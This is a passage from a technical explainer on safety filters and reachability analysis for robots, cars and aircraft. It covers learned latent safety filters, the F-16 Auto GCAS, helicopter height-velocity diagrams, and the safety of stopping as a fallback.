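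The same issue arises with learned rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that a learned reward can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different ones. To reduce the number of demonstrations needed, its method first collects some under each available set of dynamics, then collects more under the dynamics that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In experiments, it needed significantly fewer demonstrations. Researchers could try the same strategy for constraints.

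### Finding failures in camera images

Labelled images give a more direct route to *F*, because a person can mark the images in which the failure has already happened. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, combined such labels with reachability. Their *latent safety filter* has three learned parts:

1. A *world model* is a neural network trained on recordings of camera images and robot actions. Its encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and another part predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
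2. A classifier, trained on the labelled images, assigns a negative number to latent states in which the failure has happened and a positive number to the others. It serves as the margin function *g*.
3. A value function and a safety policy come from solving the safety Bellman equation, with the world model's predictions as the dynamics.

The robot follows its normal policy until the value of the predicted next state falls below a threshold, and then the safety policy takes over. The third part is trained entirely inside the world model, so the robot can learn to avoid spills without having to spill anything more.

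In one experiment, the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a network with the discounted equation, which tends to make states look safer than they are. Some world models also predict several possible next states with probabilities, and the method averages their values. If an action leads to a state with value +1 nine times out of ten and otherwise to a state with value −2, the average is +0.7. The method therefore counts the action as safe, although a robust guarantee would require ruling it out.

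Nakamura and colleagues tested how much worse a safety filter performs when it works from images instead of the true state. They used a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and has to avoid a pillar of radius 0.5 metres. One filter received the car's true state, and the other received only images and the heading. They checked both against a grid calculation, which gave the correct answer. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if nearly all the states marked safe are safe and nearly all the safe states are marked safe.

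| | Filter with the true state | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Unsafe states marked safe | about 5% | about 1% |
| Safe states marked unsafe | about 1% | about 3% |
| Safe starts from which the policy avoided the pillar | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The F1 scores were almost equal, but the errors differed. The filter with images was more conservative, and its policy was slightly worse at steering away.

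In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one clumsy attempt, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks had just started to tip. Between those steps, the blocks were in *U* but not in *F*. The filter had learned this difference from images and labels of completed failures alone.

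In tests from 50 starting positions, the arm's normal policy toppled a red block in 36% of runs, even though its training had penalised this. The filter reduced that to 20% and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%. A competing filter, which estimates the risk of failure, reduced toppling to 22% at its stricter setting but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

The hardware test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories, 150 of which were demonstrations that spilled sweets, and labelled the spills by hand. They then trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations in which the bag was sealed, so that it learned to lift the bag by the closed end. Each method made 15 runs in which it successfully grasped the bag:

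- Without the filter, the bad policy spilled sweets in 11 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag.
- With the filter, it spilled in 4 runs, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet.
- A careful policy lost one sweet in 15 runs, both with the filter and without it, so the filter did not get in its way.

Fifteen runs is a small sample, but if the filter made no difference, a gap as large as 11 against 4 would occur only about 3% of the time.

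The same filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the bags similarly but that the world model had not learned how a stiffer bag moves. A spill looks much the same with either bag, but the states that make a spill unavoidable depend on how the bag moves, so a learned *F* can transfer to a new object even when the learned *U* does not.

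### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A world model's predictions can be badly wrong in situations that its training data did not include. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a car that must avoid a region that no training recording enters. When the model predicted a drive into the region, the car in the predicted images jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions marks the approach to the region as safe.

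Besides making the learned unsafe set too small by leaving out dangers, missing data can make it too large by leaving out ways to escape. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on recordings without any right turns, and the resulting filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the pillar.

Seo and colleagues deal with hidden dangers by adding unfamiliar situations to the failure set. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks mostly agree where they have had similar training data and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement *u* measures how unfamiliar a step is. With a threshold ε and a positive scaling constant κ, the new margin is

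min( *g*, κ(ε − *u*) ),

which is the usual way to combine two failures. The rest of the method is unchanged, so the robot avoids unfamiliar states and also the states from which it could not help entering them.

The method measures the disagreement between networks for a state and an action together. Checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss the false prediction in the example, which shows an ordinary, safe-looking scene. In a test where the training data never entered the failure region, a measure based on the state alone identified 56% of the unsafe states, while the disagreement between networks identified 95%.

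The result depends strongly on the threshold ε, which Seo and colleagues set by *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to limit the rate of a particular kind of error. Raising their threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states identified as unsafe from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states identified as safe from 93% to 85%.

They also tested a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

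| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps on which the filter took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter for known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding unfamiliar states cut the failures by a third, but it also led to far more interventions and left some tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues then had a real robot arm play Jenga. When they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, the new filter prevented more collapses than the old one.

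Like the near miss in aviation, unfamiliarity is an imperfect proxy for harm. Many new situations are harmless, and a robot that always avoids them cannot gather the data that would make them familiar. Familiar situations can also be dangerous because, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge, the world model may be wrong even about situations like those in its training data. Their calibration guarantees only that the method rarely labels familiar steps as unfamiliar, which limits needless caution but not the number of dangerous steps it misses.

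### Failures specified by a picture or a sentence

With the filters described so far, a new kind of failure requires new labels and more training. That is impractical if a household wants one side of the table kept clear today and the other side tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure with a picture. The margin then measures how much the robot's current latent state differs from that of the picture. During training, the method picks random images from the recordings and treats each as the failure, so that one value function covers many pictures.

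The world model's own latent states were a poor basis for comparison. In tests on a simulated car, a filter that used them directly marked 48% of the unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an additional network on labelled pairs of images so that its similarity scores matched the distances between the car's positions. This cut the error to 8%, compared with 4% for a filter trained for a single fixed obstacle. The new filter's F1 score was 0.971 over 50 different pictures, and the fixed filter's was 0.980.

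The user also has to decide how similar a situation must be to count as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated this with labelled examples. When positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of the picture were labelled as failures, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively, including a small added margin.

On a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, the filter kept violations below 2% in 30 sweeps aimed at the forbidden area. It also recognised a forbidden area between two others that had their own filters, neither of which recognised it. The filter only works for pictures similar to those in the training data. A picture is also ambiguous, because one showing chocolates on the left side of a table could mean "nothing on the left" or "no chocolates on the table". The labelled pairs removed this ambiguity in advance by comparing only positions.

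A sentence can state the intended failure more precisely. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a pretrained network encodes the camera images together with an instruction such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", and a single value function covers all the instructions. During training, the simulator supplied the margin by measuring the distance from the arm to the named objects. An instruction can therefore only select among failures that an engineer has already defined.

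The filter worked only moderately well. When an arm moved a block past obstacles, collisions with the named objects fell from 76% of runs to 46%, while task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%.

The researchers also checked whether the sentence affected what the filter did. In the block-moving task, the arm's normal controller steered towards an object, and the arm touched it in 26% of runs when the sentence named that object and in 74% when it did not, so the filter was responding to the instruction and not just avoiding every object. With objects that had not appeared in the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the instruction made little difference.

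A designer could define failures that no formula covers by asking a general vision-language model whether an image shows one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested eleven such models on 250 images with failures and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the harmless images but only 56% of the failures. GPT-5.5 found 53% of the failures, and two models found none. A failure set that omits nearly half of the failures would lead to a very optimistic estimate of *U*, though newer models may do better. Such a model can still help people label images if somebody checks its answers.

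### One filter for several robots

A learned filter normally works only for the robot it was trained on, because the unsafe set depends on the robot's dynamics and shape. If two arms with different elbows move their hands along the same path, one elbow may hit a lamp that the other clears. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) therefore gives the filter a description of the robot as an additional input, with one entry for the position, orientation and speed of each moving part of the arms. The same network can then handle robots with different numbers of joints and assign different values to the same scene depending on the robot.

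They simulated five two-armed robots on five tasks, with a drink carton in the way. In each of five rounds, they trained the filter on four robots and also tested it on the fifth.

| | No filter | Robots used in training | Robot left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Runs that completed the task | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |

The filter reduced collisions on four of the five robots when each was left out of training. Collisions rose on the Piper, from 51.6% to 56.0%. The Franka arm was the hardest test because it has seven joints and the others have six, so the filter had to control a joint it had not been trained on. Collisions on the Franka still fell, from 66.0% to 60.4%.

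Training on four robots gave fewer collisions on an unfamiliar robot than training on one (49.8% against 54.4%), but the results varied between rounds by more than this difference. The approach avoids the error of applying one robot's unsafe set unchanged to another, but a filter that allows a collision in about half of all runs falls far short of the hard requirement that designers want.

### Representations that merge safe and unsafe states

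If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent state, a filter that works from latent states has to treat them alike, so it will either allow something dangerous or forbid something harmless.

Sometimes the camera doesn't provide the necessary information. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and defined failure as wax above 72°C. They trained one filter on ordinary colour images and another on colour and infrared images. In 20 trials, the filter trained with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to in 85% of them. The colour-only filter's state didn't include the temperature, just as the household robot's state didn't include whether the bag was open or closed.

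In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera clearly showed a spill once it had happened, so the failure set *F* was easy to learn. But a full bottle and an empty one look the same before the rice comes out. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with colour images estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake for one sequence. Missing information can therefore make the learned unsafe set *U* wrong even when *F* is learned correctly.

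Accuracy scores can hide such problems. In the wax experiment, a classifier that used colour images was 87% accurate, but most of the images showed safe wax. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring how much the images reduce uncertainty about safety. Colour images removed an estimated 22% of it and infrared images 80%. The researchers also found that training with infrared images can help even if the robot later has only a colour camera, because the world model learns to connect visible signs with temperature.

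In other cases the camera does show the danger, but the encoder discards that information. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), compression can keep enough information to reconstruct images or earn a good average reward and still lose what is needed to predict a hazard. In AnySafe, for example, the additional network was trained to compare positions, so it dropped the car's heading. When Agrawal and colleagues ran the whole filter on that network's output, the safety policy kept the car safe from 50% of the safe starting states, compared with 92% when the filter used the full latent state.

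In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (November 2026) measured how cautious a filter must be because of its representation. They label each recorded action as safe or hazardous by its outcome, then group similar actions from similar latent states into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

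Suppose the recordings fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazardous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 30 |

The overlap is 60%, because cells B and C contain 60 of the 100 safe actions. Any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazardous action must refuse both cells, so it refuses at least 60% of the safe actions. Refusing only those two cells achieves this minimum. Mootz and colleagues prove the general statement with the same argument.

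They then compared three ways of building a filter. In a simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal, with a block placed at random. The encoder receives the ball's position and speed, along with camera images that show the block. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions, so they could compare how many safe actions each refused. To test whether a representation contained any information about the block, they also made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, each with an action that is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

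| How the safety labels are used | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To train a classifier on top of an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 0% | 39% |
| To train the world model as well | 94–96% | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| To train a separate encoder for safety only | 44–46% | 16% | 86% | 72% |

The unchanged world model's latent states contained almost no information about the block. Training only required each latent state to make the next one predictable, which the encoder could achieve without recording the block's position. Adding safety labels to this training helped very little. The separate encoder did retain information about the block, and with it the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The ball hit a wall in 6% of runs and the block in 1%, compared with 37% and 11% without a filter.

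The overlap depends on how finely the recordings are divided. With 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, the overlap fell to 37% for the separate encoder and about 85% for the unchanged world model, but the separate encoder was best at every setting. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model, so a separate encoder may not always be better. They do show that a filter can seem unable to tell safe actions from hazardous ones when the problem is in the representation it receives, which a better classifier or a different threshold will not fix.

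### What a guarantee inside the model covers

Even an exact solution to the equation for a latent safety filter would guarantee only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. The guarantee concerns latent states, the classifier's failure set and the world model's predictions, so in the wax experiment a filter could keep the latent state outside the latent failure set indefinitely while the real wax burned.

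Mootz and colleagues describe two safety margins that can extend a guarantee from the latent states to the real system. One accounts for the world model's prediction errors, and the other accounts for the largest difference in safety between real states that share a latent state. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have. An engineer can calculate them in a simulator, but they apply to the real robot only as far as the simulator matches it.

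A statistical guarantee needs only labelled outcomes, so it holds however poor the filter's representation is. The calibration in the maze experiment limits the probability that a filter accepts a hazardous action to at most 2%, averaged over all hazards. The filter on the unchanged world model accepted 1.8% of the hazardous actions overall, but 15.3% of those that were hazardous only because of the block. It met the guarantee with no information about the block because most hazards involved the walls, which it could handle using the ball's position. A regulator who saw only the 2% figure could not tell this filter from the one with the separate encoder, which accepted 2.9% of the block hazards.

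The calibration also assumes that future hazards resemble those in the recordings. Mootz and colleagues recorded random actions, while a planner chooses actions that lead towards a goal. If the shortest route passes close to the block, the planner will propose hazardous actions near it more often than random pushing would, and the 2% limit no longer applies. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work.

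## How the two sets guide design

Designers use the boundary of the unsafe set *U* to decide how fast a machine may move, how good its sensors must be, when a computer should overrule whoever is in control, and what the machine should do when something breaks.

### Speed and sight

Suppose a car's sensors can confirm that the next 40 metres of road are clear. A stationary lorry might stand just beyond that, so the car is outside *U* only if it can stop within 40 metres. If the brakes take *t* seconds to respond and then slow the car at a rate *a*, the highest speed that allows it to stop within a clear distance *R* is

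*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*) − *at*.

| Clear distance | Braking | Delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 8 m/s² | None | 25.3 m/s (91 km/h) |
| 40 m | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 21.6 m/s (78 km/h) |
| 40 m | 4 m/s² (very wet road) | 0.5 s | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 80 m | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 32.0 m/s (115 km/h) |
| 80 m | 4 m/s² (very wet road) | 0.5 s | 23.4 m/s (84 km/h) |

Doubling the clear distance raises the speed limit by only about half, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

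The formula can also be used to find the sight distance that a chosen speed requires. A taxi company that wants to drive at 25 m/s on the very wet road needs about 91 metres of clear sight, so a sensor with an 80-metre range is not enough. The company can buy a better sensor, cut the delay to less than 0.08 seconds, or restrict the operational design domain to drier roads or lower speeds. These limits assume that anything out of sight is stationary. If it could be approaching, the limits are stricter, as in the earlier example of the car in fog.

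### Which detection errors matter

Detection software can miss an object or report one that is not there (a false positive). A test that counts every error equally is a poor measure of the car's safety, because most errors involve objects that could not affect the car.

Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, used reachability analysis to identify safety-critical false positives. Their example requirement is that a false positive must not make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a half-second delay, since unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. They treat the phantom vehicle as real and assume the car brakes at exactly 3.5 m/s² until it stops. If the two could still collide, the false positive counts as safety-critical.

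The calculation lets both vehicles steer in whatever way brings them together, and lets the phantom accelerate too. The *safety zone* is therefore a maximal tube, containing every state from which a collision is possible, and is much larger than *U*. The larger set suits this purpose because leaving out a dangerous error would be worse than including some harmless ones.

Topan and colleagues ran an existing detector on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. It produced 4,644 false positives, 35 of them in the safety zone. They compared the zone with a simpler one, a circle around the car whose radius was the car's stopping distance plus an allowance for the size of the vehicles. The circle contained 305 false positives, but only 22 of the 35 in the safety zone.

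The circle misses some phantom vehicles that could hit the car because it does not account for how the other vehicle can move while the car is stopping. At 10 m/s, the car needs 3.4 seconds and about 19 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. In that time, a stationary vehicle facing the car can cover 25 metres if it accelerates at 4.5 m/s², the limit in the study. A phantom 35 metres ahead could therefore hit the car if it were real, but it is outside the circle, which has a radius of about 24 metres.

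The zone takes little computing time to use. Its grid has five variables and 7.2 million points. Filling in the grid took less than four minutes, and looking up each object took 4.5 milliseconds. The result comes from a single detector and from recordings, so it does not establish how often a car would have braked. The method also judges each frame separately, although a phantom that lasts for one frame may not affect the driving.

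Missed objects need a different set, which Topan and colleagues leave to future work. One natural test is whether the car could enter *U* before its software notices the object. A car at 20 m/s with good brakes and a half-second delay needs 35 metres to stop. If it misses a stationary lorry 100 metres away for a whole second, it still has 80 metres left and can stop in time. If it misses the lorry for half a second from 40 metres away, it has 30 metres left and can no longer stop. The detector therefore has to be most reliable for objects that put the car close to the boundary of *U*, and at high speed those objects can be far away.

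### Safety filters

A *safety filter* automatically checks a machine's intended actions while the machine runs and changes any that would lead into the unsafe set. The filter can be far simpler than the system that chooses the actions, which may be a neural network or a person.

Let *A*(*x*) be the actions that keep the next state in the maximal safe set for every permitted disturbance. The *least-restrictive* filter then follows one rule:

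- if the intended action is in *A*(*x*), carry it out unchanged
- otherwise, replace it with an action from *A*(*x*)

On the road divided into cells, the filter would overrule a driver who tried to hold speed 3 six cells from the wall, but not one who held speed 2 there. From any state outside *U*, at least one action keeps the car outside *U*, so the filter always has an action to choose.

Hsu and colleagues prove that this filter lets designers treat safety and task performance separately. With the filter in place, the designer can search all policies, ignoring safety, and reach the same best performance as by searching only the policies that never enter *F*. Every filtered policy is safe, so none can beat the best safe policy. The best safe policy never enters *U*, so the filter never changes its actions or its performance.

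*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the practical benefits. Engineers have to verify only the filter. This verification does not become harder when the main controller becomes more complicated, and engineers do not have to repeat it when the controller changes. A company that retrains its driving network every month could therefore keep the same safety proof, as long as the car's dynamics and the permitted disturbances stay the same. Researchers can also test an experimental controller on real hardware with less risk of wrecking the hardware.

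Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. One reason is that a filter protects only against the failures in *F*. If *F* had not included deep water, even a perfect filter would have let the Waymo car drive into the flood.

### How a filter can spoil the task

The proof of separation compares optimal policies, but a real controller is rarely optimal for the filtered machine. With a controller designed or trained without the filter, the machine stays safe but may do its job badly.

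The least-restrictive filter intervenes only at the last moment, so it acts rarely but can do so violently. It allows a car approaching a wall at 20 m/s to hold its speed until the wall is 25 metres away, and then brakes at the full 8 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching between two controllers can also cause *chatter*, in which control passes rapidly back and forth. If the driver keeps pressing the accelerator near the boundary, the filter brakes, the car returns to a safer state, the driver accelerates and the filter brakes again. Chatter wears out the machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. Engineers can reduce it by leaving the backup controller in charge until some release condition holds, or by blending the two commands near the boundary.

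A control barrier function avoids the sudden switch by limiting how quickly the car may approach the boundary. Oh and colleagues tested such a filter in their racing simulator. At each moment, it chose the steering and pedal inputs closest to the driver's own that met the barrier condition. Of 83 people, 29 drove with this filter, 29 with a last-resort filter and 25 without help.

| | Last-resort filter | Smoother filter |
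|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Average change to the driver's inputs, on the study's scale | 0.305 | 0.184 |

The smoother filter intervened more often but more gently. Its drivers felt more in control, found the ride smoother and were more satisfied. It also reduced failures compared with unaided driving, and the two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The term "least restrictive", which describes the states a driver may visit, is therefore a poor guide to how restricted the driver feels.

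Oh and colleagues did not train the filter against a hostile opponent. A rival can always swerve into the car beside it, so a filter that guarded against this would forbid overtaking. This choice meant they could not guarantee that collisions would never happen.

A filter can also stall the task. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, studied robot arms that had learned tasks by imitating recorded demonstrations. Such controllers often make mistakes in situations the recordings did not include. If a filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid a person's hand, the arm may end up in a position that no demonstration contained, and the controller may never resume the task.

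Their own filter keeps the arm on its intended path and only slows or stops it. Before each short movement, it checks that the arm could complete the movement and then brake to a stop along the same path without breaking the safety rule, whatever nearby objects do within stated limits. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stop that passed. This stop is a backup policy, as described earlier, and it keeps the arm in positions familiar to the controller. The controller receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs.

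In simulation, Römer and colleagues gave an arm three tasks on a table with a moving obstacle, with 100 attempts at each task:

| Filter | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Same motion system with no filter | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |
| Stopping on the path, no contact allowed | 69% |
| Stopping on the path, gentle contact allowed | 72% |

In another test, a real robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached for other blocks on the same table. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with the path-keeping filter and in 43% with the barrier function. Across all the real tasks, the arm finished about as often without a filter as with the path-keeping filter, but without one it broke the safety rule in every run.

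The 4% is so low that this barrier function is probably a poor match for these tasks, and other barrier functions may do better. The comparison still shows how much the choice among safe actions can matter, since both filters aim to keep the arm safe and the proof of separation gives no reason to prefer either. The path-keeping filter handles moving obstacles, but if somebody leaves a box on the arm's path, the arm can only stop in front of it until the controller plans a new path.

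A designer can also adapt the controller to the filter, instead of the filter to the controller as in these designs. Oh and colleagues describe planners that predict when the filter would intervene and choose a route that avoids the intervention. For example, a car might slow down a little before a busy junction so that the filter never has to brake hard there. This recovers the performance established by the proof, but the designer has to adjust the controller whenever the filter changes.

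### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety filter that has saved lives. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

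The system uses the aircraft's position and current capabilities to compare its predicted path with a stored terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it starts the recovery "at the last instance", rolling the wings level and pulling 5 g. In the terms used here, this manoeuvre is the backup policy, and the system starts it just before it would be too late.

By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s (about 390 knots) loses about 140 metres if it needs a second to roll upright. It then loses about 290 metres more in a 5 g pull to level off, so the system has to act about 430 metres above flat ground. A pilot who pulled at 9 g could still escape from about 290 metres. The trigger is therefore slightly conservative, but a crash is close to unavoidable by the time the system acts.

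The designers of Auto GCAS could not add a large margin because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. Suppose a pilot practises diving attacks and plans to pull up at 600 metres. A trigger at 430 metres would never interfere, but adding 200 metres of margin would raise it to 630 metres, and the system would take over on every attack. Pilots would soon distrust it or switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues list freedom from such nuisance interventions, along with safety, among the properties of a good filter. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot override it.

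Pilots resisted the system at first, but in SpaceDaily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot*, Skoog, from the test community, describes a "complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction in 2014. A late trigger leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft model, so the designers needed strong evidence that the recovery works. The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010.

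Auto GCAS has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the official count in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system. The count is undated. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of its Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many when she announced in December 2026 that Israel would fit it to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

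The F-16's automatic recovery should intervene late, but the racing simulator's safety filter should intervene early. A pilot may need the recovery once in a career, so it hardly matters that the maneuver is violent, and triggering it early would interfere with ordinary flying. A racing driver is near the edge of the safe set at almost every corner, so the filter acts often and has to be gentle.

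### Flying a helicopter so that it can land without an engine

Designers can also give the boundary to the pilot as a chart. If a helicopter's engine fails, the pilot can often land by *autorotation*. The helicopter glides down while upward airflow keeps the rotor turning, and the pilot tilts the nose up near the ground to slow down. Autorotation fails from some combinations of height and speed, so every helicopter type has a *height-velocity diagram* that marks the combinations to avoid.

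Manufacturers determine the diagram through test flights, which are dangerous because they are meant to find the edge of the unsafe region. In *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions*, Kirchner, Ball and colleagues instead computed the diagram from a model of the helicopter. They worked for the US Navy and wanted a method that engineers can use before a new type of helicopter has flown.

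Their state has six variables: vertical speed, horizontal speed, rotor speed, height, horizontal position and engine power. In a safe landing, the aircraft is within a foot of the ground, descending at no more than 8 feet per second and moving horizontally at no more than 6 knots. They computed the backward reachable tube of this landing set, which contains every state from which some sequence of controls leads to a safe landing. The unsafe set contains all other states.

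Taking the complement of a goal's tube works here because a helicopter without power cannot stay in the air. Each flight ends on the ground, either gently or hard, so avoiding the failure set is the same as reaching the landing set. A machine that can wait indefinitely, such as a car, can avoid failure without reaching any goal.

A grid over six variables would be enormous, so Kirchner and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for each starting state. In one example, the engine fails at 500 feet and 75 knots, and the computed landing takes 9.06 seconds. Late in the descent, the aircraft's forward motion speeds up the rotor, and the energy stored in the rotor then softens the landing. At 75 knots, the forward motion has as much energy as about 250 feet of extra height would provide.

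The computed unsafe region has two parts. One covers low speeds at moderate heights, where the helicopter has too little kinetic energy and too little height to gain more. The other covers high speeds close to the ground, where the pilot has no time to slow down. The region excludes hovering just above the ground, where the fall is short, and hovering high up, where the pilot can dive to gain speed.

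The diagram depends strongly on the choice of disturbances. A helicopter hovering at 200 feet with a working engine is in no danger, and is in the marked region only because the designers allow for an engine failure at that moment. Kirchner and colleagues assumed that the helicopter loses all power at once, which gives the largest unsafe region. But their model also assumes a perfect recovery that begins the instant the engine fails. A human pilot needs time to notice and react, so the diagram is optimistic for people, and they plan to add this delay. Without the delay, the region may suit a computer that performs the landing itself, another use they propose.

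### When stopping is not safe

A filter's backup policy must end in a state where the machine can safely remain, and the usual choice is to stop. This works for a slow warehouse cart. At 1 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², it stops in 25 centimetres and can wait there until somebody comes, as long as it is not blocking a fire exit.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it can fly in circles through airspace known to be clear. This is safe only until the fuel runs out, so the state has to include the fuel level, and the aircraft has to leave the circle while it can still reach a runway. A spacecraft approaching another one has an easier option, because certain elliptical paths keep it circling its target with the thrusters off, so it stays clear even if they fail.

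A car that stops in a motorway lane depends on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. A driver at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 101 metres to stop. If the car has stopped 80 metres past a bend that hides it, that driver can avoid it only by swerving. A collision could injure the stopped car's passengers, but the car is still safe under Fraichard's passive motion safety because it would be at rest when hit.

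SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls the end of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition allows the vehicle to stop in its path or leave the traffic lane first, and it leaves that choice to the designer. The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping originally required the car to slow down in its own lane with its hazard lights on.

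Stopping can also cause problems when many cars do it at once. During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Other drivers can go round one stationary car, but many stationary cars can block a street to all traffic, including ambulances. This problem doesn't show up in an analysis of one car at a time, which models the rest of the traffic as still moving even though a power cut affects every car in the area at once.

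Fallbacks that rely on human help have the same weakness, because staffing that is ample when cars have independent problems is inadequate when many cars share one. If 300 cars stop within a few minutes, each needs one minute of a remote worker's attention, and ten workers are on duty, the last car waits about half an hour.

Like the 30-second timer in the hospital example, a time limit can be added to *F*. If *F* includes blocking a junction for longer than a set time, the junction is no longer a safe place to wait, so the filter has to stop the car before the junction or get it to the kerb. A car at 10 m/s can stop in 1.25 seconds, but it may need ten seconds or more to find a gap and pull over. Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions become less reliable as the backup manoeuvre gets longer, so the guarantee of reaching the kerb is weaker than the guarantee of stopping in the lane.

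Walking robots are harder still, because many of them fall over when they lose power. Cutting the power is the standard emergency response on ordinary industrial machines. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop to cut the power either immediately or after bringing the machine to a controlled halt. For a two-legged robot, an immediate cut can cause the injury that the emergency stop is meant to prevent. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up releases roughly 500 joules when it falls, whereas Römer and colleagues limited their arm to 0.265 joules in a collision with a hand that is free to move.

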